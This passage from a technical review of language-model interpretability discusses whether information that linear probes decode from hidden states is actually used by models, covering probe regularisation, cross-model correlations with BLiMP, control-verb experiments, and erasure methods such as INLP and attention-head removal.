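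Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looked for unused information in small trained networks. Their two-layer transformers completed strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Linear probes could estimate how many brackets were open at each point, but removing the directions the probes had found did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random attention link.

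This makes sense because choosing the right closing bracket requires knowing the type of the last open bracket, not how many are open. However, the probes' directions did matter in attention, which compares vectors called queries and keys that each layer computes from the hidden states. When Sharma and colleagues removed the corresponding components from the queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket fell by at least 0.778. Anyone claiming that a model does not use some information therefore has to specify where in the model.

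In an experiment with OLMo-2-1B, a generative language model, where an intervention is made seems to matter more than its direction. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences from a random process with hidden states and probed for the best possible estimate of the process's current state. The probe on OLMo was accurate, but the interventions failed to steer the output. They failed even when they replaced the model's entire hidden state at the chosen point, so a badly chosen direction can't explain the failure.

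*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models encode which broader category a concept belongs to. This information was linearly decodable in all four models, with accuracy between about 0.5 and 0.9. In Qwen3 14B, the corresponding directions often had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions, whereas in two Llama models they scored relatively well on both measures. Decodable information therefore often affects the output, but we can't tell from the probe's accuracy when it does.

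### Training tasks that make a property irrelevant

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) examines whether a probe can still find tense in a network's hidden states when the network has been trained on a task for which tense is useless.

They used MNLI, an inference test with about 393,000 sentence pairs for training. In each pair, the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, about 70,000 for training, so that tense couldn't help a network tell the three answers apart. They also made two similar sets, one in which every subject was singular (about 102,000 pairs) and one in which every object was singular (about 43,000).

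The researchers trained four networks on each collection. One added up the word vectors of a sentence. The other three were bidirectional LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence in both directions, and differed only in how they combined the hidden states into one vector. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks on equally large random samples of ordinary MNLI pairs. They then froze all the networks and trained probes with one hidden layer on sentences in which the property did vary. The words that revealed the property in the test sentences did not appear in the probe's training sentences, so memorising words couldn't explain a high score.

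The table gives the range of probe accuracies across the four networks, in per cent.

| Property | Chance | Property varied in training | Property fixed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50 | 80.4–82.9 | 78.4–82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 50 | 76.6–81.5 | 75.7–79.5 |
| Number of the object | 50 | 72.7–76.1 | 72.4–75.5 |

Making a property useless for the task hardly changed how well a probe could recover it. Much of the information came from the pretrained GloVe word vectors the networks started with, which already reflect tense and number. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense in the fixed-tense networks fell to between 61.4% and 63.1%, which is still above chance and about the same as in the comparison networks.

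When the researchers tested their automatic sorting rules on sentences with existing labels, the rules agreed with those labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so some sentences with the wrong tense or number probably remained in training. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial strings of letters. One string "followed" from another if both began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, which didn't affect the answer. A probe could still tell whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. The smaller the network's hidden state, the less accurately the probe detected the c, while accuracy on the main task stayed about the same, so networks with spare capacity seem to keep information they don't need.

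These networks are not transformers, and language modelling is a different kind of task. Predicting words in ordinary text often does require tense and number, so BERT and GPT-2 are unlikely to encode them only by accident. But a property that was useful somewhere in training may still have no effect on a particular prediction. Ravichander and colleagues show that high probe accuracy can't establish whether a property has such an effect.

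### When the best-fitting probe points the wrong way

So far, the probe has found information that the model does not use. A probe can also predict a property very well and still miss the direction that the model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens with regression probes, which predict a quantity rather than a class.

Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the hidden states' coordinates are uncorrelated, so that we can work out the probe's weight on each one separately. For example j, let z be its position along one such direction and f the quantity to predict, both measured from their averages. The probe chooses the weight w that minimises

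Σ over j of (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, which statisticians call regularisation, and λ sets its strength. With n examples, the best weight is

w = covariance of z and f / (variance of z + λ/n)

Now suppose that a direction has nothing to do with f. In a finite sample, the covariance will still not be exactly zero. Its typical size is the spread of z times the spread of f, divided by √n, where spread means standard deviation. Without a penalty, we then divide this by the variance of z, which is its spread squared. So the typical weight is

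spread of f / (spread of z × √n)

and it grows without limit as the spread of z shrinks.

Suppose f has a spread of 1 and there are 10,000 examples, so √n is 100. The table compares two directions unrelated to f with a third that has a genuine correlation of 0.5 with f. The penalty in the last column is λ = 100, so λ/n is 0.01.

| Direction | Spread | Covariance with f | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty |
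|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, little variation | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | about 0.01 |
| Unrelated, more variation | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| Related | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Without a penalty, the probe puts its largest weight on a direction unrelated to f. This barely affects its predictions, because positions along that direction vary by only about 0.01, so a weight of 1 changes the prediction by about 0.01. The probe can therefore fit well while pointing mostly along an unrelated direction. A real model may have thousands of such directions. The penalty cuts the weight on the unrelated direction to about a hundredth of its size and leaves the useful weight almost unchanged.

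Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They gave the model prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and trained probes to predict the year from the layer-8 hidden state at the end of the name. Then they copied one person's value along the probe's direction into another person's hidden state, for example from someone born in the 1980s to someone born in the 1920s. If the model uses that direction for birth year, its prediction should move towards the 1980s. The intervention loss is the average squared difference, in decades, between the model's new prediction and the actual decade of the person whose value was copied.

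| Direction | Probe's squared error | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the interventions themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The probe without a penalty fitted the years best, but intervening with it gave the same loss as not intervening. Intervening with the regularised probe, which fitted less well, roughly halved the loss.

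I see two reasons for caution about the size of this contrast. Emneby and colleagues tried a range of penalties and reported the one with the lowest intervention loss, which favours the regularised probe. Copying a value along the unregularised direction also moved the hidden state less than a tenth as far as with the regularised probe, because hidden states for different people vary so little along that direction. The result shows that these natural differences don't affect the output, but a much larger push might have had some effect.

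The usual test on new examples would have revealed the problem here. When Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the people, the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the regularised probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But the test doesn't always reveal the problem. In a small transformer trained on an artificial random process, the unregularised probe was about ten times as accurate as the regularised one even on new sequences, yet changing the hidden state along the unregularised probe's direction had almost no effect.

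The Llama probe predicted birth year, which is a quantity. Grammatical number and tense are classes, so probes for them are usually classifiers, which this formula does not cover. It is still unknown whether unregularised grammar probes point in the wrong direction to a similar degree.

### What a failed probe leaves open

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that a model lacks some information. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* calls extractability necessary but not sufficient for use. This is true if extractability is measured by an ideal probe that receives everything the output depends on, because a model can't use information that isn't there. But a linear probe on a single token can miss information that the model uses.

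A linear probe may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. Suppose a network uses two values, (h₁, h₂), to encode plural subjects as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and singular subjects as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the plural points from the singular ones, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four correctly. But |h₁ + h₂| is 2 for every plural subject and 0 for every singular one. Each layer of GPT-2 and BERT contains a small network that could compute something like this, so later layers might use information about grammatical number that a linear probe failed to find.

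The information may also be at another token. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* found that BERT passes number from a noun to its verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence. A researcher who probed only the noun and the verb would miss that part of the route. Probes barely found agreement errors in GPT-2's hidden states for verbs, perhaps also because the information was at another token.

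Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that probe accuracy was a poor guide to which hidden states affected the answer of a transformer trained to count shapes in an image. The model has a hidden state for each patch of the image and takes its answer from a separate summary token. In the middle layers, probes could not reliably read the count from the hidden states of patches containing shapes. Yet when Huang and Chang copied the hidden state of one shape from an image with two shapes into an image with one, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their hidden states had no effect on the answer.

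The final-layer result resembles the case of "keys" at the top of GPT-2, since the answer comes from a different token. The middle-layer result is more surprising. In images with more shapes, copying moved the answer toward the correct count, but often not all the way. Each patch may contain a rough signal that the model combines with others, which would explain why a probe can't read an exact count from a single patch.

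A direction in a hidden state may strongly affect a model's output and still be a poor one for a probe. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports such a case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both text and images. The probes classified prompts by which of two kinds of task they contained. A probe on the full hidden state was always right, and probes on single random directions averaged 82.5% accuracy. A probe on the direction with a very strong effect on the output reached only 54.0%, so ranking directions by probe accuracy would have missed it.

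A low weight in a probe does not rule out a causal role either. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) shows why with brain signals. If one signal affects a person's response only through a second, a decoder that receives both can give the first no weight, even though it is a cause of the response. Layers in a language model form a similar chain. A probe that combines all the layers, like the one by Tenney and colleagues, might give almost no weight to the layer that first computes whether the subject is singular or plural, because a later layer contains the result.

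## Whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour

If probes reveal grammatical knowledge that models use, better probe scores should go with better grammatical choices. Researchers can test this without changing anything inside a model. They can check whether the models with the highest probe scores also choose the grammatical sentence most often, or whether a single model chooses correctly on the same sentences where the probe succeeds.

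### Relative clauses in three masked models

An early comparison suggested that a model's probe scores might not match its grammatical behaviour. *A Closer Look at Linguistic Knowledge in Masked Language Models* (Mosbach, Degaetano-Ortlieb and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a masked model with about a ninth as many parameters as BERT. The researchers focused on relative clauses, such as "who eat vegetables" in "Children who eat vegetables are likely to be healthy". They took sentences from fiction and made some of them ungrammatical, for example by changing "a woman who sought to attract stares" to "a woman which sought to attract stares". They then trained linear probes to distinguish the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

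The best probes were right 84.6% of the time for BERT, 85.5% for RoBERTa and 83.0% for ALBERT. A rule that accepts any sentence containing "who", "which" or "that" scored 73.7%. But when "who" wrongly replaced "which", as in "I never saw a penny in royalties, who was all right with me", the probes detected the error at most half the time. Most training sentences with "who" were grammatical, so the probes may have partly learned to accept sentences containing it.

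Mosbach and colleagues then tested the trained probes on 32 diagnostic sentences, which were variations on four originals. Some separated the noun from its clause, as in "a debate on one of the most famous television channels which was about". The RoBERTa probe, which had scored highest on the main test, classified every grammatical diagnostic sentence as ungrammatical. Mosbach and colleagues credit RoBERTa with recognising wrong agreement, but the probe's rejection of ungrammatical sentences is weak evidence for this because it also rejected all the grammatical ones.

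These sentences tested the probes, not the models' own predictions. When the researchers masked the "who", "which" or "that" in other sentences, RoBERTa's top prediction was grammatical in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of clause. That was at least as good as BERT in every category and better than ALBERT in nearly all of them. RoBERTa therefore had the best predictions despite having the worst diagnostic results. Variations on four sentences are too few to rank the models, but they do show that a probe can fail on a construction that the model itself handles correctly.

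### A test across 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues ran the comparison on a much larger scale. Their 32 models were all four sizes of GPT-2, 17 other generative models, seven models with two-way attention, and four encoder-decoder models. They did not test BERT, but they did test RoBERTa in two sizes.

They trained three syntactic probes on parsed newspaper sentences: the structural probe, a variant that may only rotate the hidden states and stretch or shrink each dimension, and a head-word probe. The head-word probe picks out the word each word depends on, so it also has to get the direction of the edge right. For each model, they chose the layer where the probe did best on newspaper text, applied that probe to the grammatical sentence in every BLiMP pair, and measured the share of correct edges. They compared this with the share of pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence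 the higher score.

Probe scores and grammatical behaviour could correlate because some models have generally better hidden states. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe on a task that has little to do with syntax. The probe takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their static GloVe vectors.

They fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

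BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the line accounts for. Adjusted R² corrects for the small fit that even a useless predictor achieves by chance, so it can fall below zero. The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if no real relationship existed. The control appears twice because the structural and head-word probes often did best at different layers.

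| Probe | Slope β₁ | Adjusted R² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| Rotated structural | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | −0.033 | 0.998 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.117 | 0.031 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose structural probe finds ten percentage points more edges should score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the three syntactic probes is a statistically significant predictor of BLiMP accuracy. The only significant result in the table is for a control probe, and that effect is small.

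Agarwal and colleagues also examined 13 grammatical phenomena separately, with stricter p-values to allow for the number of tests. Syntactic probes correlated significantly with accuracy only on anaphor agreement ("The cats licked themselves" versus "The cats licked itself"). The structural probe had an adjusted R² of 0.268 (p = 0.019), and its rotated variant had 0.364 (p = 0.002). But the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well, with an adjusted R² of 0.299 (p = 0.009), although nothing in its training concerned word forms. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into a single correlation. On subject-verb agreement, where a model has to find the right noun, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative.

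Agarwal and colleagues also tested the parts of the tree that seem to matter most. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb has to agree with "prints", so the critical edge connects "prints" and "aggravate". If the model relies on such edges, it should tend to choose the right verb form, here "aggravate" over "aggravates", in sentences where the probe finds the critical edge. They tried this on four hard test sets, two on agreement and two on sentences with words like "what" and "who". In three of the four, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of items for most models.

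Lastly, Agarwal and colleagues compared the probe's scores on the pairs a model got right with its scores on the pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 test sets had at least five models with significantly better scores on the pairs they got right. They conclude that syntactic probing doesn't reliably reveal what a model knows about syntax, and that behavioural tests remain the better standard.

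### How much a missing correlation proves

The results are good evidence against a strong relationship between probe scores and grammatical behaviour, but weaker evidence that there is no relationship at all. With 32 models, an adjusted R² of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.57. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of this size would give a significant result only about six times in ten. Even that estimate assumes the models are independent, although four are versions of GPT-2 and another four belong to the Pythia family.

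Some of the BLiMP scores are also doubtful. Three of the models are versions of ELECTRA trained to detect replaced words rather than predict missing ones, so scores based on their word predictions may mean little. BLiMP's average also gives equal weight to very different constructions, as Graichen and colleagues point out.

The 40% to 60% match rate is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a probe finds the critical edge in 90% of sentences, and the model gets 50% of the pairs right. If the two have nothing to do with each other, they will match on

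0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

or 50% of items. But now suppose that the model needs the edge and never succeeds without it. All of its correct answers then fall among the 90%, and the match rate rises only to 60%, because on the other 40% of items the probe succeeds and the model fails. A low match rate can therefore come from a difference in difficulty between the two tasks. To separate this from a real lack of connection, one would have to compare each model's match rate with the rate expected by chance.

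A parse tree may also not be what a model needs to choose between the sentences in a pair. In "The cats licked themselves", both "cats" and "themselves" depend on "licked", and no edge joins the two words that have to agree. A model could also identify the subject perfectly and still fail to retain whether it is plural. Most of the edges that count towards a probe's score, such as the one between "the" and "cats", are irrelevant to the choice.

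With a generative model, the probe may also be testing for structure that the model builds too late to help it choose the verb. The probe looks for the edge between "prints" and "aggravate" using the verb's own hidden state, which GPT-2 computes only after choosing between "aggravate" and "aggravates".

Finally, a comparison between models can't show what happens inside any one of them. All 32 models might depend on syntactic information but differ in how easily a linear probe can read it. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on hidden states, and they say that without a correlation there is nothing further to investigate causally. That doesn't follow, because a model can use syntactic information even if probe scores don't correlate with accuracy across models.

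If BERT's parse-tree score is a few points higher than GPT-2's, we can't infer that BERT will make better grammatical choices, although this inference is common. Across the models tested here, such differences in score predicted almost nothing about grammatical choices.

### Who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave"?

Comparing models has limits, so Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, measured probe scores and behaviour on the same sentences in the same model. In "John told Mary to leave" (object control), Mary is supposed to leave, while in "John promised Mary to leave" (subject control), John is. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets object control right and subject control wrong.

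They wrote 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, split evenly between the two types. To test behaviour, they either asked the model who was understood to leave or had it choose between two paraphrases, then compared the probabilities of the two answers. They also trained linear probes to identify the right person from the model's hidden states. The table gives four results for versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of generative models, that were trained to follow instructions. A score of 0.5 is chance.

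| Model and task | Sentence type | Behaviour | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, question | Told | 0.583 | 0.847 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, question | Promised | 0.250 | 0.903 |
| 14 billion parameters, paraphrase | Told | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| 14 billion parameters, paraphrase | Promised | 0.583 | 1.000 |

Lu and colleagues added a third measure, intermediate between behaviour and the probe. They applied the model's own output layer to hidden states from every layer and checked which of the two names got the higher score. This requires no trained classifier, so a good result can't come from something a probe learned. Over all 48 sentences, the small model scored 0.510 on behaviour, 0.667 on this measure and 0.833 on the probe. All seven models they tested showed the same order, allowing for ties. They conclude that the models encode who leaves but fail to use it in their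 answers, especially when the nearest noun is the wrong one.

The order partly reflects how the scores were calculated, however. The behavioural score is an average over two tasks, whereas each of the other two is the best result from many attempts. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers could choose from 200 probes, one for each pairing of 40 layers with five combinations of words. If 200 independent probes guessed at random on 24 sentences, we would expect about two of them to get at least 18 right, a score of 0.75. Real probes on neighbouring layers are not independent, so the effect should be smaller. Choosing the best probe inflates the lower scores but can't produce scores of 0.903 or 1.000.

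The appendices raise a more serious problem for the small model. The probe could have learned that "promised" points to the first person mentioned, even if the model doesn't represent who leaves. All eight German sentences of this type use the same verb, "versprach". Lu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on verbs that the probe had not seen in training, and the small model's score fell from 0.903 to 0.472. On "told" sentences, the probes passed the same test in every model. This difference between the two types could come from the probes rather than from what the models represent, because verbs like "promised" were much less varied in the data, and a probe that treated every unfamiliar verb like "told" would produce the same pattern.

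The larger model passed, with 0.972 on unseen verbs, so the probe seems to have found a general distinction in that model. But here the behavioural score is the weaker evidence. When Lu and colleagues averaged over the order of the answer options, the model's accuracy on "promised" sentences was 0.938 in one version of the task and 0.958 in another. Another scoring method, which did not average over order, gave 0.500. The model can evidently use the information to answer, but whether it does depends heavily on how the question is put.

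Little remains of either headline gap, because the small model's probe had probably learned about verbs and the large model's gap nearly disappears under a fairer behavioural test. There are also only 24 sentences of each type, so one sentence changes a score by about four points.

Lu and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. In the small model, pushing the states along the probe's direction changed none of the answers they had hoped to correct. Copying in entire hidden states from another sentence corrected some, and worked best ten layers above the layer where the probe peaked. In the larger model, copying also worked best about ten layers above the probe's peak. A probe's best layer therefore isn't always the layer that matters most for the answer, although the best layers for probing and copying were close in the two models without instruction training.

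### Probes that judge whole sentences

The probes described so far recover parse trees or the relation between two words. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, instead trained a probe to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. They wanted to know whether models distinguish grammaticality from likelihood. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, and the sentence may well be more likely than a long, correct one about something unusual.

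Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged copies of them by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They trained a linear probe to separate the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state of the last token, usually a full stop. They then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had written or judged, using six generative models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, which did not include GPT-2.

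For single sentences, they measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where chance is 0.5. They computed string probability as the average log-probability per token, so that long sentences would not score lower just because of their length. On BLiMP's sentences, taken out of their pairs, string probability reached about 0.58 to 0.62 and the probe 0.71 to 0.79.

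On minimal pairs the picture was more mixed. The table gives the range of accuracies across models, in per cent.

| Pairs | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 75–80 | 80–88 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 79–88 | 88–97 |
| Anaphor agreement | 98–99 | 90–98 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | 82–89 | 71–78 |
| Dutch pairs, four models | 75–86 | 69–84 |

The probe also did worse than string probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle". Wang and colleagues count this in the probe's favour, because both sentences are grammatical and a probe that detects only grammar shouldn't separate them. Probe scores correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability, at 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP.

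Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested 25 generative models, including the four GPT-2s, with an even simpler probe. Its direction is the average hidden state of grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones. On BLiMP pairs, the probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of string probability to 6.9 points above it, and the probe tended to compare better in larger models. Training the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones lowered its accuracy by at most 3.2 points, so it wasn't simply detecting likelihood.

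Li and Kim also found signs of ungrammaticality at the word where the error occurs, in all 25 models. This qualifies Davis and colleagues' finding that probes could barely detect agreement errors in GPT-2. Errors do seem to leave some linear trace in GPT-2, although Li and Kim tested many kinds of error and counted a probe as successful if it was reliably at least five points better than one trained on shuffled labels.

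Li and Kim think that relying on probabilities alone may underestimate the models' grammatical knowledge. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the probe was trained to recognise errors from thousands of labelled examples, while string probability involves no such training and also reflects word frequency and meaning. String probability can therefore score poorly on single sentences even if grammar influences it.

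The position of the probe also matters, because by the time a generative model processes the full stop, it has already assigned a probability to every token in the sentence. The hidden state at the full stop can affect only the text that follows. Information that the sentence was ungrammatical might help the model predict that text, since careless writing tends to stay careless, but it can't have contributed to the string probability that researchers compare it with.

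### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. Someone who says "The key to the cabinets are on the table" usually knows that the verb should agree with "key" and has made a slip.

Some researchers treat probe results as a measure of a model's competence. *XCOMPS* (2025), a set of minimal pairs about concepts in several languages, calls probing "a direct measure of competence". *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) interprets probe results on minimal pairs the same way. On this reading, a model that scores 0.583 in behaviour and 1.000 by probe has the competence, but its behaviour fails to show it.

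The other interpretation is that the probe has found information the model doesn't use for the prediction being tested. The information might be a by-product of another computation, or the model might use it to predict a different word. If so, the gap between probe scores and behaviour would not be a failure to express that information.

*Representation in large language models* quotes the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone, who defines competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". By this definition, an accurate probe doesn't by itself show that a model is competent in making grammatical choices, because the information it reads may play no part in producing those choices and so wouldn't explain them.

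Whether the distinction fits language models at all is also disputed. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that current models show no meaningful gap like the one in humans. People struggle with sentences that nest one clause inside another several times, and the usual explanation is that they run short of memory or time. The paper argues that there is no reason to expect more time or working memory to change how a language model handles such sentences.

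But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists other kinds of limits on models: the format of the prompt, the way words are split into tokens and the form the answer has to take. A model that can't answer a question in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability. For example, the larger Qwen3 model's accuracy on "promised" sentences rose from 0.583 to over 0.93 when the researchers balanced the answer options. This better behavioural test gave evidence of an ability that the earlier test had missed.

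The two readings therefore lead to different predictions. If a model has hidden competence, some fair change to the task should reveal it, and altering the information inside the model should then change its answers. Neither should happen if the model never uses the information for the task. A researcher who finds a gap between a probe's results and a model's behaviour has to try at least one of these two tests before calling the information knowledge.

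## Testing use by removing information

To find out whether a model uses a property, a researcher can erase information about it from the hidden states partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) named this method in *Amnesic Probing*. If BERT fills in "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" because its hidden states encode that "keys" is plural, it should make more mistakes when that information is erased.

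Almost any damage to a network makes its predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If that does as much harm, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property. The second restores the erased labels as extra input and retrains the part of the network after the erasure. If the predictions recover, the missing property can account for the damage. If they don't, the erasure probably also removed something else.

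### Iterative nullspace projection

The erasing technique came from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, who wanted to remove gender from word vectors. Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, starts with an ordinary linear probe, with weights θ and constant b. The probe responds only to the part of a hidden state h that lies along θ, and the next step deletes that part:

P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²

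h′ = Ph

Here I is the identity matrix and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Since θᵀPh = 0 for every h, the probe now gives the same output for every word.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and the probe for plural nouns has θ = (1, 1) and b = 0. The projection then turns (h₁, h₂) into ((h₁ − h₂)/2, (h₂ − h₁)/2).

| Word | Hidden state | Probe's score | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (3, 1) | 4 | (1, −1) |
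| key | (−1, −3) | −4 | (1, −1) |
| dogs | (1, 3) | 4 | (−1, 1) |
| dog | (−3, −1) | −4 | (−1, 1) |

"Key" and "keys" have become identical, but later layers could still tell either of them from "dog".

In a real model, one projection is rarely enough because several directions carry part of the information. The researcher trains a new probe on the projected states, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label. Applying all the projections in order gives the erased state, h′ = Pₖ … P₂P₁h. Each round removes one dimension for a property with two values, and up to one per label for a property with more. In the example, a second round would leave (0, 0) for every word.

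### Six properties erased from BERT

Elazar and colleagues erased six properties from the last hidden states of the smaller BERT at masked positions and counted how often BERT still predicted the missing word. Before any erasure, it predicted the word correctly 57.0% of the time on the texts they used for the first three properties in the table and 57.7% on the texts for the other three. The table's figures are percentages, except for the numbers of directions.

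| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Words predicted, property erased | Words predicted, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 71.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.3 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.4 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of named entity | 95 | 90.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
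| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The result for the 12 broad parts of speech is the most convincing. Erasing them lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 23.7 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by 2.4. The errors were also the kind expected from losing part-of-speech information. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%, and in one sentence BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". In 12,700 places where the text had a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards. Accuracy recovered completely when the researchers gave the part-of-speech labels back to the model.

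The experiment shows nothing for dependency labels. INLP ran for 20 rounds with 41 labels each, for a total of 820 directions. The hidden state has only 768 dimensions, so both the erasure and its control removed almost everything in it.

Phrase boundaries are a clear example of information that probes can decode but that has little effect on the output. The probes scored well over 80%, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet erasing the boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by only about one percentage point. BERT may have used them earlier in the network. Erasing the start of a phrase reduced accuracy most at layers 5 and 7, though the loss was small even there.

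Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the sentences without masks, so it only had to reproduce a visible word. They found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance in that setting (p = 0.871). The rank correlation between probe accuracy and lost word predictions, calculated from their figures, is −0.09. At masked positions it is −0.71, so the properties that were easiest to probe tended to matter least. But with only six properties, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant. Properties with many labels are also harder to probe and require removing more directions, which could produce a negative correlation by itself. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance.

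The layers where a property mattered also differed from those where probes could read it. At masked positions, erasing broad part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only in the upper layers.

### Where BERT needs grammatical number

Subject-verb agreement allows a sharper test than word prediction in general, because the choice between "goes" and "go" depends on one property, grammatical number. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* applies INLP to the agreement sentences from Wikipedia, where BERT fills in a masked verb. It erases number from BERT's representation of either the subject noun or the masked verb, one layer at a time. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points.

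| Layer | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased from the noun | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erased from the masked verb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

At these layers INLP removed between 15 and 64 directions, and removing as many random ones never cost more than a point.

BERT depends on the noun's hidden state for information about number up to about layer 8, and on the verb's from layer 9 on. Probes could read number from the noun's hidden state almost perfectly at every layer, including the last four, where erasing it from that state had no effect because BERT was by then using the copy in the verb's.

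Erasing grammatical number from the verb's representation at layer 7 also did not harm agreement, although probes could already detect it there. Later layers could presumably collect it again from other words, since agreement suffered only where probes on later layers also failed to recover the number. So when an erasure has no effect, the model may still use the property but have another copy of it.

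BERT also encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. In the first six layers, the noun and verb probes point in roughly opposite directions, perhaps because a form like "hit" is singular as a noun and plural as a verb. In later layers, the directions are mostly perpendicular. Removing the verbs' directions from a noun did not hurt agreement, and neither did removing the nouns' directions from a masked verb. This is a better control than removing random directions, because the removed directions do encode number, but for the other kind of word. The result makes it unlikely that general damage explains the losses in the table.

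### Removing attention heads from GPT-2

*Probing via Prompting* tests the smallest GPT-2 by removing parts of the network instead of directions. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, units that collect information from other positions in parallel. The method first turns GPT-2 into its own probe. The input is a sentence, a separator and the words to label, and GPT-2 predicts a special token that stands for the right label. A prefix of 20 or 200 trained vectors comes before the input and takes the place of an instruction. With an untrained GPT-2, the prefix did hardly better than always choosing the most common label, so the prefix can't have learned the tasks alone.

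For each property, the experiment removes the 96 heads that together do best at the labelling and measures how well the other 48 predict ordinary text, using the average negative log-probability of the next token. This was 3.42 for the intact model and 6.94 when the 48 remaining heads were chosen at random.

| Property | Accuracy by prompting, % | Most common label, % | Loss after removal | Excess over random removal |
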